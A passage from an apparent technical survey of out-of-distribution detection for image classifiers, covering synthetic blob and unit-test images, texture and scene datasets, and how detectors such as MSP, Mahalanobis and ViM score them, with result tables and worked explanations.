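2. Blur the image with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it. The width of the filter, $\sigma$, is 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 or 4 pixels, chosen at random for each image.
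3. Set every value below 0.75 to 0.

The 2018 paper does not give a blur width, so its blobs may have had a different range of sizes.

After the first step the image is ordinary pixel noise. The blur pulls all values towards the average of 0.7, and the cutoff of 0.75 lies just above that average, so only places where many ones happened to cluster stay bright. How much survives depends on the blur. If the filter treats each colour channel separately, and the weighted averages roughly follow a bell curve, their standard deviation away from the borders is

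$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{4\pi\sigma^2}} \approx \frac{0.13}{\sigma}$$

and the share of values above the cutoff is about $1 - \Phi(0.39\,\sigma)$.

| Blur width in pixels | Standard deviation after the blur | Colour values that survive | Pixels that are not black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.086 | 28% | 63% |
| 2.5 | 0.052 | 17% | 42% |
| 4 | 0.032 | 6% | 17% |

The last column is higher because each pixel has three colour values and only one has to be kept for the pixel to show a colour. With the narrowest blur, 44% of pixels keep exactly one value and are red, green or blue. Another 17% keep two and are yellow, magenta or cyan, and 2% keep all three and look pale grey. The image therefore has patches of strong colour on a black background.

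The colours depend on the assumption that each channel is blurred separately. Some image software also blurs across the three channels unless the programmer prevents it, which makes the channels nearly equal and turns the shapes pale grey. With complete mixing, only about 16% of the values remain at the narrowest width.

### What blobs add to noise

Blobs have smooth regions because the blur correlates nearby pixels. Before the cutoff, two values $d$ pixels apart in the same channel have a correlation of about $e^{-d^2/4\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the blur width. With $\sigma = 1.5$, the correlation is 0.89 for direct neighbours, 0.37 at three pixels and 0.02 at six.

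The blobs also have sharp edges. The cutoff changes 0.74 to 0 but leaves 0.76 unchanged, so brightness jumps by three quarters of the full range along a continuous line. Inside that line, the remaining values vary little, and they average 0.80 at the narrowest width. Early network layers that detect edges therefore respond to the outlines, and later layers receive closed, rounded shapes.

Blob images still lack nearly everything that makes an image a picture of something. The shapes have no parts and no shading to suggest a light source or a solid body. The blobs in one image are also about the same size, while a photograph contains both large areas and fine detail, such as fur or grass.

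The same recipe gives different pictures at different resolutions. An independent patch of blurred noise covers about $4\pi\sigma^2$ pixels, or 28 at the narrowest blur. A CIFAR-sized image has room for about 36 such patches, which form a few recognisable shapes. An image of 500 by 375 pixels, a typical size in ImageNet, has room for about 6,600 at the narrowest blur and 900 at the widest. From a normal viewing distance, it looks more like speckled cloth than a group of blobs.

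### Blob scores from 2018

In their 2018 experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues included blobs in the tests of all five classifiers. FPR95 here is the share of in-distribution images falsely flagged when the detector catches 95% of the blobs.

| Classifier | Classes | MSP: FPR95 | MSP: AUROC | With Outlier Exposure: FPR95 | With Outlier Exposure: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 10 | 3.7 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 100 |
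| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 16.2 | 94.5 | 0.6 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 58.0 | 75.3 | 12.1 | 97.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 79.4 | 48.2 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Places365 | 365 | 73.7 | 41.9 | 0.1 | 100 |

The baseline AUROC falls steadily as the number of classes rises. The Places365 classifier is more confident about a blob image than about a real photograph of a scene 58% of the time. Noise also tends to be harder to detect with more classes. But the five classifiers differ in image size and subject, and two of them in network design, so the table can't separate the effect of the number of classes from the effects of these other differences.

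Outlier Exposure had its most striking effect on Tiny ImageNet. Blobs had the worst FPR95 of the eight test sets with the plain classifier and the best after fine-tuning. FPR95 on the two noise sets stayed above 45%, possibly because the auxiliary outliers were photographs. From these, the network could learn to be unsure about images with outlines and smooth areas but no familiar object, a description that fits blobs much better than noise.

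A side experiment in the same paper also suggests that local similarity to photographs affects detection. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight in training, the detector improved on the hardest anomalies but became slightly worse on noise, which they describe as lacking "plausible local statistics". Local similarity can't fully explain the results, though, because blobs and Gaussian noise ended with the same FPR95 on CIFAR-100, 12.1%.

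Blob scores also seem to be more spread out than noise scores, at least for small images. The sum of FPR95 and AUROC, the measure of spread also used for noise, exceeds 100% by 33 points for CIFAR-100 and 28 for Tiny ImageNet, but by only 16 for Places365, whose network normally takes much larger images. The smaller spread would make sense if a network averages over many more shapes in a large image, although three classifiers are limited evidence.

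#### A density model and another training loss

An anomaly score can also come from a density model instead of a classifier. PixelCNN++, for example, estimates the probability of a whole image by predicting each pixel from the ones before it, and an improbable image counts as an anomaly. Hendrycks and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10, and it separated blobs from CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 93.2%. A version of Outlier Exposure adapted to density models raised the AUROC to 99.5%.

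The unmodified model did much worse on photographs of house numbers, with an AUROC of 15.8%. These photographs are mostly smooth and low in contrast, so each pixel is easy to predict, and the model rates them as more probable than the kind of images it was trained on. The interior of a blob should also be easy to predict, but the sudden jumps at the edges presumably make blob images improbable enough to detect.

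In *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019) changed the loss used for Outlier Exposure. Their version, OECC, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda_1\Big(A - \mathbb{E}\big[\max_c p_c(x)\big]\Big)^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_{x'} \sum_{c=1}^{k} \Big|\frac{1}{k} - p_c(x')\Big|$$

where $x$ is an ID image, $x'$ an auxiliary outlier and $A$ the network's accuracy on its training set. The middle term keeps the average confidence on ID images close to that accuracy. The last term pulls every class probability on an outlier towards $1/k$, as the original loss does, but measures the gap by absolute differences instead of logarithms.

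On CIFAR-100 the FPR95 for blobs fell from 12.1% with the original loss to 1.3%, while on CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.6% to 1.5%. The loss alone may not explain the CIFAR-100 result, because Papadopoulos and colleagues fine-tuned that network for 30 epochs, compared with ten in the 2018 experiment. That network's classification accuracy was 73.1%, lower than the 75.7% of the network without outlier training.

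Averaged over eight test sets, OECC reduced the FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 38.5% to 28.9%. Half of that reduction came from the three sets of generated images (blobs and two kinds of noise), and another third came from house numbers. On the remaining four sets, all photographs, the FPR95 fell by 1 to 5 points.

### Seventeen OOD unit tests

In software development, a unit test checks that one part of a program does one simple thing correctly. Bitterwolf and colleagues applied the idea to classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, using 17 kinds of generated image that any good detector should reject. Some were already in use and others were new. In the recipes below, 0 is dark and 1 is full brightness.

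| Test | Recipe |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | Every colour value drawn evenly between 0 and 1 |
| Gaussian noise | Mean 0.5, with a standard deviation between 0.05 and 0.5 chosen for each image |
| Rademacher noise | Every colour value 0 or 1 with equal probability |
| Pixel permutation | An ImageNet photograph with its pixels in random order |
| Smooth pixel permutation | The same, followed by a blur 1 to 8 pixels wide |
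| Black | All values 0 |
| White | All values 1 |
| Shades of grey | One random brightness for the whole image |
| Monochrome | One random colour for the whole image |
| Tricolour | Three equal stripes in random colours, upright or level |
| Primary tricolour | The same, with every colour value either 0 or 1 |
| Horizontal stripes | 4 to 20 level stripes in random colours |
| Vertical stripes | 4 to 20 upright stripes in random colours |
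| Smooth noise | Uniform noise after a blur 10 to 85 pixels wide, stretched so that the values run from 0 to 1 |
| Smooth noise+ | The same, with each colour channel stretched separately |
| Smooth colour | Similar haze, varying only moderately around one random colour |
| Blobs | The three steps described above |

Each test has 400 images, with the sizes and file formats of randomly chosen ImageNet images. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the test's images at the threshold where it accepts 95% of in-distribution images.

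The paper links black, white and grey images to a malfunctioning or covered camera. Although the paper does not make these comparisons, static resembles a picture taken in the dark at high amplification, stripes resemble a damaged video signal, and smooth noise resembles a badly out-of-focus picture. All these images are idealised versions of the faults. For example, a covered lens rarely gives values of exactly 0 because sensors produce some noise, and a detector could treat a slightly noisy dark frame differently from a perfectly black one.

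The number 400 is also misleading for the all-black and all-white tests. The images in each test differ only in size, and an ImageNet classifier resizes every image to a fixed size before processing it. The network therefore receives the same image 400 times, and a detector accepts either all of them or none. The grey test is only slightly more varied, since an ordinary image file can store just 256 levels of grey.

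### Detectors that accept a black image

Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate the results with a vision transformer (ViT) and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network whose design borrows from transformers. Some networks train on ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 classes, before they learn the thousand classes of ImageNet-1K. The cosine detector scores an image by the angle between its features and the nearest class mean. The table gives the percentage of OOD images that each detector accepts at the 95% threshold.

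| Network | Detector | Black | White | Grey | Monochrome | Rademacher | Horizontal stripes | Smooth noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, ImageNet-21K first | MSP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| | ViM | 0 | 100 | 46.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Mahalanobis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1K only | MSP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60.5 | 0.8 |
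| | ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.0 | 24.5 |
| | Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 27.5 |
| | Cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27.5 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-21K first | MSP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| | ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 41.2 | 0 | 0 |
| | Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.8 | 42.5 | 0 | 0 |
| | Cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K, the Mahalanobis detector accepts every black, white, grey and Rademacher image, while the plain MSP accepts none of them. A system built on that Mahalanobis detector would raise no alarm if its camera went dead. ViM, the Mahalanobis detector and a variant called relative Mahalanobis distance each fail several tests on at least 21 of the 26 models for which the paper counts such failures, while the cosine detector does so on only seven.

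Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that the distance-based methods give trustworthy results on black, white and grey images with only a few networks, including ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Even with one of these ViTs, ViM accepts every white image and 46% of the greys, but no black ones. The greys are spread evenly from dark to bright, so the detector may be accepting the brighter half.

The monochrome column shows why tests that look redundant can be useful. With the pretrained ConvNeXt, the Mahalanobis detector accepts every grey image but only 2.8% of random colours, so a test on random colours alone would have missed the fault almost completely. A colour is grey when its three values are equal, and random colours are seldom close to that. The chance that no two of the values differ by more than a tenth of the full range is also 2.8%. The exact match is probably luck, and the paper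 does not say which colours passed, but the results fit a detector that accepts greys and near-greys and rejects other colours.

#### Level stripes and upright stripes

The MSP has its own weakness with horizontal stripes. The pretrained ConvNeXt accepts 13.5% of them but only 0.2% of vertical stripes, although the patterns differ only in direction. The gap is wider for two versions of DeiT3, a transformer with a different training recipe, which Bitterwolf and colleagues test without pretraining. The two models accept 34.8% and 57.5% of horizontal stripes, and both accept 0.5% of vertical ones.

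One possible reason is that many landscapes consist of horizontal bands of sky, water and sand. ImageNet-1K includes seashores and lakeshores, and training usually mirrors images left to right but does not rotate them by 90 degrees. The predicted classes would show whether this explanation is right, but the paper does not list them.

### Why a blank image can look normal

The paper reports the failures of distance-based detectors without giving a mechanism. The definition of the Mahalanobis distance suggests one. For the images used to fit it, the average squared distance to their own class mean is exactly the number of features, $d$:

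$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (h_i - \mu_{y_i})^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h_i - \mu_{y_i}) = \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma\big) = d$$

The base-size ConvNeXt has 1,024 features, so a typical training photograph lies at a squared distance of around 1,000 from its class mean. The distance is this large because photographs of one class differ in hundreds of small ways that add up.

A blank image has no detail that could produce such differences. If its features differ from the nearest class mean by only half a standard deviation in each of 1,024 uncorrelated directions, its squared distance is 1,024 × 0.25 = 256, and the detector rates it as more normal than almost any real photograph. The detector has an upper limit for the distance but no lower one, so it accepts images that are unusually close to the mean.

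ViM is also one-sided, because it penalises long residuals but never short ones. That would explain why the two methods fail so similarly on ConvNeXt, with 41.2% and 42.5% on Rademacher noise for the pretrained version. This explanation is untested, but comparing the distances of black images with those of ordinary photographs would test it directly. The failure must also depend on how the network represents a blank image, since the Mahalanobis detector on the pretrained ViT rejects every image in the table.

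Relative Mahalanobis distance, designed to improve detection of OOD images that closely resemble the training classes, still accepts all black, white and grey images on the pretrained ConvNeXt. It fits one additional bell curve to the training features of all classes together and subtracts the distance to that overall distribution from the distance to the nearest class. If a blank image is close to both the class mean and the overall mean, the difference between the two distances is also small.

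Two scores for CLIP show more clearly how a small change in the formula can matter. CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with captions. It can classify without further training by comparing an image with the phrase "a photo of a ..." for each class. Bitterwolf and colleagues scored each image by either its highest similarity to any of these phrases or the highest value after a softmax over all classes. With the smaller of two CLIP models, the similarity score failed 15 of the 17 tests and the softmax score failed one. With the larger model, the similarity score failed 14 and the softmax score failed none.

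Suppose a blank image has a similarity of 0.25 to all thousand phrases, while a photograph of a dog has 0.25 to the right phrase and 0.15 to the others. The highest similarity is the same for both, but after the softmax the blank image gets 0.100% for every class and the photograph gets 0.111% for the right one. That difference is enough, because a detector only needs to rank images by score. The softmax makes the score depend on how much one class stands out from the others, and on a blank image probably none does.

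### The same detector on different networks

Results for other pretrained convolutional networks contradict the pattern in the table above, where MSP looks safe and distance-based methods do not. The numbers below are failures out of 17. ReAct caps unusually large feature values before computing the energy score. BiT is a large residual network, and the last EfficientNet was trained partly on 300 million photographs labelled by another network.

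| Pretrained network | MSP | Energy with ReAct | Mahalanobis | ViM | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, base size | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt, tiny size | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| BiT | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 4 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EfficientNet-B7, noisy student | 0 | 0 | 15 | 16 | 0 |

On BiT, the usual order is reversed. MSP accepts 81% of the photographs with shuffled pixels and 93% of those shuffled and then blurred, while the Mahalanobis detector passes every test. On EfficientNet-B7, MSP passes every test and ViM passes only one.

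The number of failures can depend on the training data even when the architecture stays the same. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested several ViTs of equal size with the Mahalanobis detector. The ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K had no failures, and the one without pretraining had four. The ViT with CLIP training on image-caption pairs from the web had 11, and the one then also trained on a large part of ImageNet-21K had 16. This last ViT was the most accurate classifier of the four, with 87.2% on ImageNet-1K, so high accuracy does not imply few failures.

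Blobs are seldom the hardest of the 17 tests, but they reveal faults that plain colours do not. MSP on two of the CLIP-trained ViTs fails only the blob test, accepting 18.0% and 17.5% of the images. On EfficientNetV2, the ordinary energy score accepts 10% of blobs, and adding ReAct raises this to 100%. ReAct caps large feature values because OOD images are expected to produce a few unusually large ones. The cap also lowers the scores of ID images, and if it lowers the scores of blobs less than those of photographs, blobs look more normal by comparison. The same detector rejects every plain black or plain white image, so a test for a dead camera would not have revealed the fault.

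## Photographs of textures

Generated stripes and blobs have edges and smooth areas but lack the grain and irregular shading of a real surface. Close-up photographs of bark, knitting or dried mud have that grain and shading, and usually show no whole object. Most OOD tests take such photographs from the Describable Textures Dataset (Textures or DTD). Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2014), in *Describing Textures in the Wild*, originally built it to teach computers to describe surfaces in words. They sorted 5,640 pictures by pattern, regardless of the object shown, which later caused problems when other researchers used the pictures as outliers.

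### Forty-seven adjectives

Cimpoi and colleagues started with 98 English words that earlier perception research had identified as texture terms. They dropped "corrugated", which describes the shape of a surface more than its look, and "messy", which need not correspond to anything visible. They also merged near-synonyms such as "coiled" and "spiralled". That left 47 adjectives, including striped, bubbly, knitted, cracked, scaly and veined.

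Searching Google and Flickr for these words and related terms produced about 100,000 images. Paid online workers removed poor-quality images and kept only those that a texture almost entirely filled. Three workers then voted on whether each remaining image fitted its adjective. The researchers checked the 200 or so most popular images for each adjective and kept 120.

Pictures of recognisable objects were not filtered out, and the paper's own examples include striped shirts and the veined wings of butterflies. *Describing Textures using Natural Language* (2020), which later added written descriptions to the pictures, left out the categories "freckled" and "potholed" because they consist mainly of human faces and road scenes, respectively.

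### What survives at 32 pixels

According to the dataset's Hugging Face page, the images range from 300 by 300 to 640 by 640 pixels, and the pattern covers at least 90% of each image. Shrinking them to CIFAR's 32 by 32 pixels reduces each side by a factor of 9 to 20.

A repeating pattern needs at least two pixels per repeat, one light and one dark, so a row of 32 pixels can hold at most 16 repeats. A tablecloth with eight pairs of squares across the picture gets four pixels per pair and still looks chequered. A jumper with 60 stitches across gets about half a pixel per stitch. If the software averages neighbouring pixels as it shrinks the picture, the stitches blend into the plain colour of the wool. If it instead keeps only pixels at regular intervals, they can form a coarse pattern that the jumper does not have.

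Some textures shrunk for a CIFAR classifier resemble the plain colours and soft hazes of the generated tests. Cropping a small patch instead would preserve the fine detail but might show only a stitch or two of a fabric. ImageNet classifiers commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so the photographs shrink at most threefold and keep most of their detail. CIFAR and ImageNet classifiers are thus tested on rather different versions of the same photographs.

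### A cat with elephant skin

Neighbouring pixels in a texture photograph are related much as they are in any other photograph, but the image seldom shows the outline of an object. A classifier that recognises objects mainly by their surfaces might therefore be overconfident on textures. A well-known 2018 experiment suggested that many classifiers of the time did rely on surfaces.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, such as a cat with elephant skin. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface of another. People and four convolutional networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, while 77.9% of those from ResNet-50, a standard network, matched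 the texture.

The bias came from the training images as well as the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time, up from 22% when trained on the originals. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) aims to strengthen shape bias by spacing out the positions that a network's pooling layers sample.

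Texture photographs are not necessarily hard to detect. ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 81.4% for a patch of elephant skin alone, but Geirhos and colleagues had selected texture pictures that all four networks classified correctly, and elephant skin is good evidence of an elephant. Paisley fabric doesn't resemble any animal, so a network that relies on surfaces might match it to none of its classes and reject it more readily than a network that relies on shape. The experiment measured which of two familiar cues prevails, so it doesn't show how confident a network is when the surface is unfamiliar.

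Comparing the same detector on networks trained on ordinary and repainted images would be a more direct test. It would not isolate the effect of texture bias, though, because training on the repainted images also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of detectors, reports that data augmentation helps OOD detection and cites the repainting method as one example. It also cites five other works, and several of those methods do not target texture, so the benefit may have little to do with texture bias.

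### Texture scores from 2018

Hendrycks and colleagues obtained the following results on textures in their 2018 experiment. FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images that the detector falsely flags when it catches 95% of the textures.

| Classifier | MSP: FPR95 | MSP: AUROC | With Outlier Exposure: FPR95 | With Outlier Exposure: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 7.2 | 97.5 | 0.2 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 42.8 | 88.4 | 12.2 | 97.7 |
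| CIFAR-100 | 71.5 | 73.8 | 54.4 | 84.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 76.4 | 70.4 | 4.8 | 98.5 |
| Places365 | 84.1 | 66.6 | 49.9 | 91.4 |

With the plain MSP, textures are the hardest photographs only for the Tiny ImageNet and SVHN classifiers, whereas they should be the hardest for every classifier if texture bias determined these results. The other four sets of photographs have FPR95 values between 52.3% and 67.3% for Tiny ImageNet and between 5.6% and 6.4% for SVHN, where the margin is small. For CIFAR-10, scenes from Places365 and objects from CIFAR-100 are both harder than textures. Tiny ImageNet's images are 64 by 64 pixels and keep more surface detail than those in the CIFAR tests. But the Places365 classifier normally takes much larger images still, and two sets of ordinary photographs are harder for it than textures.

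Outlier Exposure removed nearly all the detection errors on textures for Tiny ImageNet but left many for CIFAR-100. The class lists may be one reason. CIFAR-100 includes sea, cloud and plain, and a texture shrunk to a blue or green haze could be mistaken for one of them. CIFAR-10 has only animals and vehicles, and its FPR95 fell to 12.2%.

The Places365 row has a good AUROC but a poor FPR95. After Outlier Exposure, a texture on average scores higher than only 8.6% of the scene photographs, but the highest-scoring 5% of textures score higher than about half of them. In the full dataset, 5% is 282 pictures, slightly more than two categories of 120. Most pictures in the "potholed" category show roads, and Places365 has classes for streets and highways, so those pictures are arguably ID for this classifier. Layered rock and cracked earth might also look like canyons and deserts. The published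 results give only one figure for the whole set, without the breakdown by category that would show whether a few such categories are responsible for the poor FPR95.

### Detectors change places

On some ImageNet classifiers, the detectors that work best on textures are among the worst on other photographs. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) compared nine detectors on textures and on iNaturalist, a set of 10,000 photographs of 110 plant species. Their texture set leaves out four categories that overlap with ImageNet classes.

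The experiments used the convolutional network BiT, trained only on ImageNet-1K, and a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The Residual detector uses only the length of ViM's residual, the part of the feature vector outside the main directions of variation in the training data. KL Matching compares an image's full list of class probabilities with the typical list for each class. Here, FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the ID images, so the values are not comparable with those from 2018.

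| Network | Detector | Textures: FPR95 | Textures: AUROC | Plants: FPR95 | Plants: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | MSP | 76.7 | 79.8 | 64.1 | 87.9 |
| | Energy | 73.9 | 81.1 | 75.0 | 84.5 |
| | KL Matching | 51.1 | 86.9 | 33.3 | 93.0 |
| | Residual | 11.2 | 97.7 | 80.4 | 76.8 |
| | Mahalanobis | 14.1 | 97.3 | 65.0 | 85.7 |
| | ViM | 4.7 | 98.9 | 55.7 | 89.3 |
| ViT | MSP | 48.6 | 87.1 | 19.0 | 96.1 |
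| | Energy | 28.2 | 93.4 | 6.2 | 98.7 |
| | KL Matching | 44.1 | 88.8 | 14.8 | 96.9 |
| | Residual | 33.8 | 92.2 | 6.6 | 98.6 |
| | Mahalanobis | 25.2 | 94.2 | 2.1 | 99.5 |
| | ViM | 20.3 | 95.3 | 2.6 | 99.4 |

With BiT, the residual detector has the second-best AUROC of the nine detectors on textures and the worst on plants. The MSP is last on textures but fourth on plants, ahead of Mahalanobis. The residual detector and the MSP also switch order with RepVGG, another convolutional network, but the reversal is milder. The residual detector leads by 93.1% to 78.6% on textures and trails by 86.1% to 87.1% on plants. With the ViT, the residual detector beats the MSP on both sets.

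In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) found a similar reversal on small images. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on textures and on scenes from Places365, using the same FPR95 convention as Wang and colleagues.

| Detector | Textures: FPR95 | Textures: AUROC | Scenes: FPR95 | Scenes: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
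| MSP | 35.0 | 89.9 | 42.3 | 88.9 |
| Energy | 51.8 | 89.5 | 54.9 | 89.3 |
| LogitGap | 33.0 | 90.7 | 39.4 | 89.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 27.9 | 92.7 | 47.7 | 84.9 |
| Outlier Exposure | 10.6 | 98.0 | 13.5 | 97.1 |

Mahalanobis does better than the MSP on textures and worse on scenes, by both metrics. LogitGap, proposed by Liang, Hou and colleagues, measures how far the largest logit is above the others. It improves on the MSP for both sets but remains worse than Mahalanobis on textures. The energy score has nearly the same AUROC as the MSP on textures but accepts far more texture images as in-distribution, so detectors that use logits can differ considerably. Outlier Exposure does much better than the other detectors on both sets, although it had the advantage of training on outliers.

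### What the logits leave out

The reversal on BiT has a geometric explanation. BiT computes 2,048 features and maps them linearly to 1,000 logits, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any logit. A detector based on logits or probabilities cannot detect changes in those directions.

A hypothetical network with three features and two classes shows the effect. Its first and second logits equal its first and second features. Neither logit depends on the third feature, which is close to zero for training images.

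| Image | Features | Logits | MSP | Size of third feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar dog | (4, 0, 0.2) | (4, 0) | 98% | 0.2 |
| Knitted wool | (4, 0, 3) | (4, 0) | 98% | 3 |
| Unfamiliar flower | (2.2, 1.8, 0.3) | (2.2, 1.8) | 60% | 0.3 |

The MSP easily separates the flower from the dog, but it cannot separate the wool from the dog. A detector that measures only the third feature detects the wool but not the flower, because it does not measure which class the image resembles or how clearly.

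Measurements on BiT are consistent with this. Wang and colleagues report an average residual length of 8.16 for textures, 4.65 for plants, and 5.04 and 5.16 for two other sets of outliers. They also tested NuSA, which scores an image by the angle between its feature vector and the directions that affect the logits. NuSA uses no information about individual classes, yet its AUROC on textures is 95.5%, compared with 86.9% for the best detector that uses only logits or probabilities.

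It is less clear why textures have such long residuals. One possibility is that a pattern that fills the picture activates the same features at every position, whereas a dog activates its features over only part of the picture. The network averages over positions before it computes the logits, so on a striped texture, the features that respond to stripes could reach averages that no ordinary photograph produces.

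The ViT has 768 features, fewer than the number of classes, so its logits can in principle retain all the information in the features. This may be one reason the order of the detectors changes less on the ViT. Its pretraining on about 21,000 classes may be another, and the comparison cannot separate the two.

ViM adds the two kinds of evidence. Its score ranks images in the same order as

$$\alpha \lVert r \rVert - \log \sum_{j} e^{z_j}$$

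where $r$ is the residual, $\alpha$ the scaling constant and the second term the energy score. A long residual or small logits can each make an image look anomalous. On BiT this gives the best result on textures, but on plants, where the residuals are short, ViM is only third.

Textures favour one kind of evidence so strongly that they can also distort an average over several test sets. On BiT, the residual detector has a slightly higher mean AUROC than KL Matching over the paper's four sets, 84.1% to 83.6%. Without textures, its mean is lower, 79.6% to 82.5%. Wang and colleagues warn that a set with a central theme may be easy to "hack", meaning that a method can gain a lot by exploiting one peculiarity of the images. The gap between the best and the average of their nine detectors is 10.5 points on textures and 6.1 on plants.

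The label "far-OOD" is for outliers that don't closely resemble the training classes. Zhang and colleagues apply it to textures for both CIFAR and ImageNet, but for different reasons. For CIFAR they cite the images' content and low-level statistics, while for ImageNet they grouped the sets by how well detectors had performed on them. No single label describes how hard textures are to detect, since on BiT they are easy for the residual detector and hard for the MSP.

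### Zebras among the stripes

A texture can belong to an object from one of the classifier's training classes. Four of the 47 adjectives correspond directly to ImageNet-1K classes: bubbly (bubble), honeycombed (honeycomb), cobwebbed (spider web) and spiralled (spiral). Wang and colleagues removed the 480 pictures in these categories and kept the other 5,160.

Reducing the dataset to 43 categories removed only a minority of the overlap with ImageNet-1K. In hand-checked samples, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that 25.6% of images in the full dataset and 20.0% in the 43-category version were ID. The "striped" category, for example, often shows zebras, which are an ImageNet class. ImageNet-1K also includes chainlink fences, stone walls and velvet, all of which can fill a picture with a pattern. About 1,000 of the remaining 5,160 pictures are therefore probably ID, and removing more categories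 would also discard many valid outliers. Zebras and honeycombs are not a problem for a CIFAR-10 classifier, because neither is a CIFAR-10 class.

The overlap puts the best scores on BiT in a different light. Suppose a detector rejects every true outlier and treats the ID pictures in the set like any other ID images, of which it accepts 95%. With 20% ID pictures, it would accept 19% of the set and have an AUROC of 90%:

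$$0.20 \times 95\% = 19\%, \qquad 0.80 \times 100\% + 0.20 \times 50\% = 90\%$$

The residual detector, Mahalanobis and ViM all score better than that. ViM accepts only 4.7% of the set, so it must reject more than three quarters of the ID pictures. Even if sampling error were hiding a true ID share of 16%, ViM would still reject about 70% of them. These detectors apparently flag zebra stripes along with paisley, which improves their scores. In practice, flagging an extreme close-up may be sensible if the classifier would mislabel it, but it doesn't show that the detector can tell known classes from unknown ones.

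The residual detector still outperforms the MSP on the true outliers. Even if the MSP accepted every ID picture in the set, it would have to accept about 71% of the true outliers to reach its total of 76.7%. The residual detector accepts at most 14% of them, even if every picture it accepts is a true outlier.

The overlap suggests another explanation for a result that Wang and colleagues found puzzling. ViM accepts 20.3% of textures with the ViT and only 4.7% with BiT, although the ViT is better on most other sets. They suggest that the ViT responds strongly to local patches, even when the whole object is missing. But 20.3% is close to the 19% expected of a detector that rejects every true outlier, and a stronger network may recognise more of the zebras. The ViT's AUROC of 95.3% is above 90%, so it can't be treating all the ID pictures like ordinary ImageNet photographs. Separate scores for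 the ID and OOD pictures would show how much of the ViT's apparent weakness comes from accepting true outliers.

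## Photographs of scenes: Places365, LSUN and SUN

Photographs of scenes such as kitchens, harbours and streets contain many objects, unlike texture photographs, which rarely show a whole one. Researchers use scene photographs as outliers because their categories are places, while most classifiers are trained to recognise objects. A network trained on cats, trucks and ships has no correct label for a kitchen. This reasoning is less safe for a classifier with a thousand classes, because a photograph of a kitchen probably contains objects from several of them.

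### Four collections of places

Places365 has 1,803,460 training photographs in 365 categories, from airfield to zen garden. LSUN (Large-scale Scene Understanding) has many more photographs but only ten kinds of scene. Seven are rooms, such as bedrooms, kitchens and classrooms, and the other three are bridges, churches and towers. OOD tests usually draw on LSUN's test split of 10,000 photographs, as Liang and colleagues did. SUN is older, with roughly 130,000 photographs in 899 categories. iSUN is a subset of 8,925 SUN photographs collected for research on where people look in a picture.

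A detector can flag noise, blobs and textures by their unusual pixel statistics alone. Scene datasets contain ordinary photographs, which in principle differ from the training images only in subject.

One result suggests that scene photographs also differ from CIFAR-10 images at the pixel level. Hendrycks and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, a density model that predicts each pixel from earlier ones without using class labels, on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC was 52.4% on CIFAR-100, close to chance, but 74.8% on Places365 and 76.4% on LSUN. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same source, and most of their images show one object. A kitchen at 32 by 32 pixels has more edges than a single frog, which probably makes its pixels harder to predict.

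### Scenes and object classifiers

In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues tested four object classifiers on Places365 and LSUN. FPR95 here is the share of in-distribution images that the detector wrongly flags as out-of-distribution when it correctly flags 95% of the scene images.

| Classifier | Scenes | MSP: FPR95 | MSP: AUROC | With Outlier Exposure: FPR95 | With Outlier Exposure: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
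| SVHN | Places365 | 5.6 | 98.1 | 0.1 | 100 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 6.4 | 97.8 | 0.1 | 100 |
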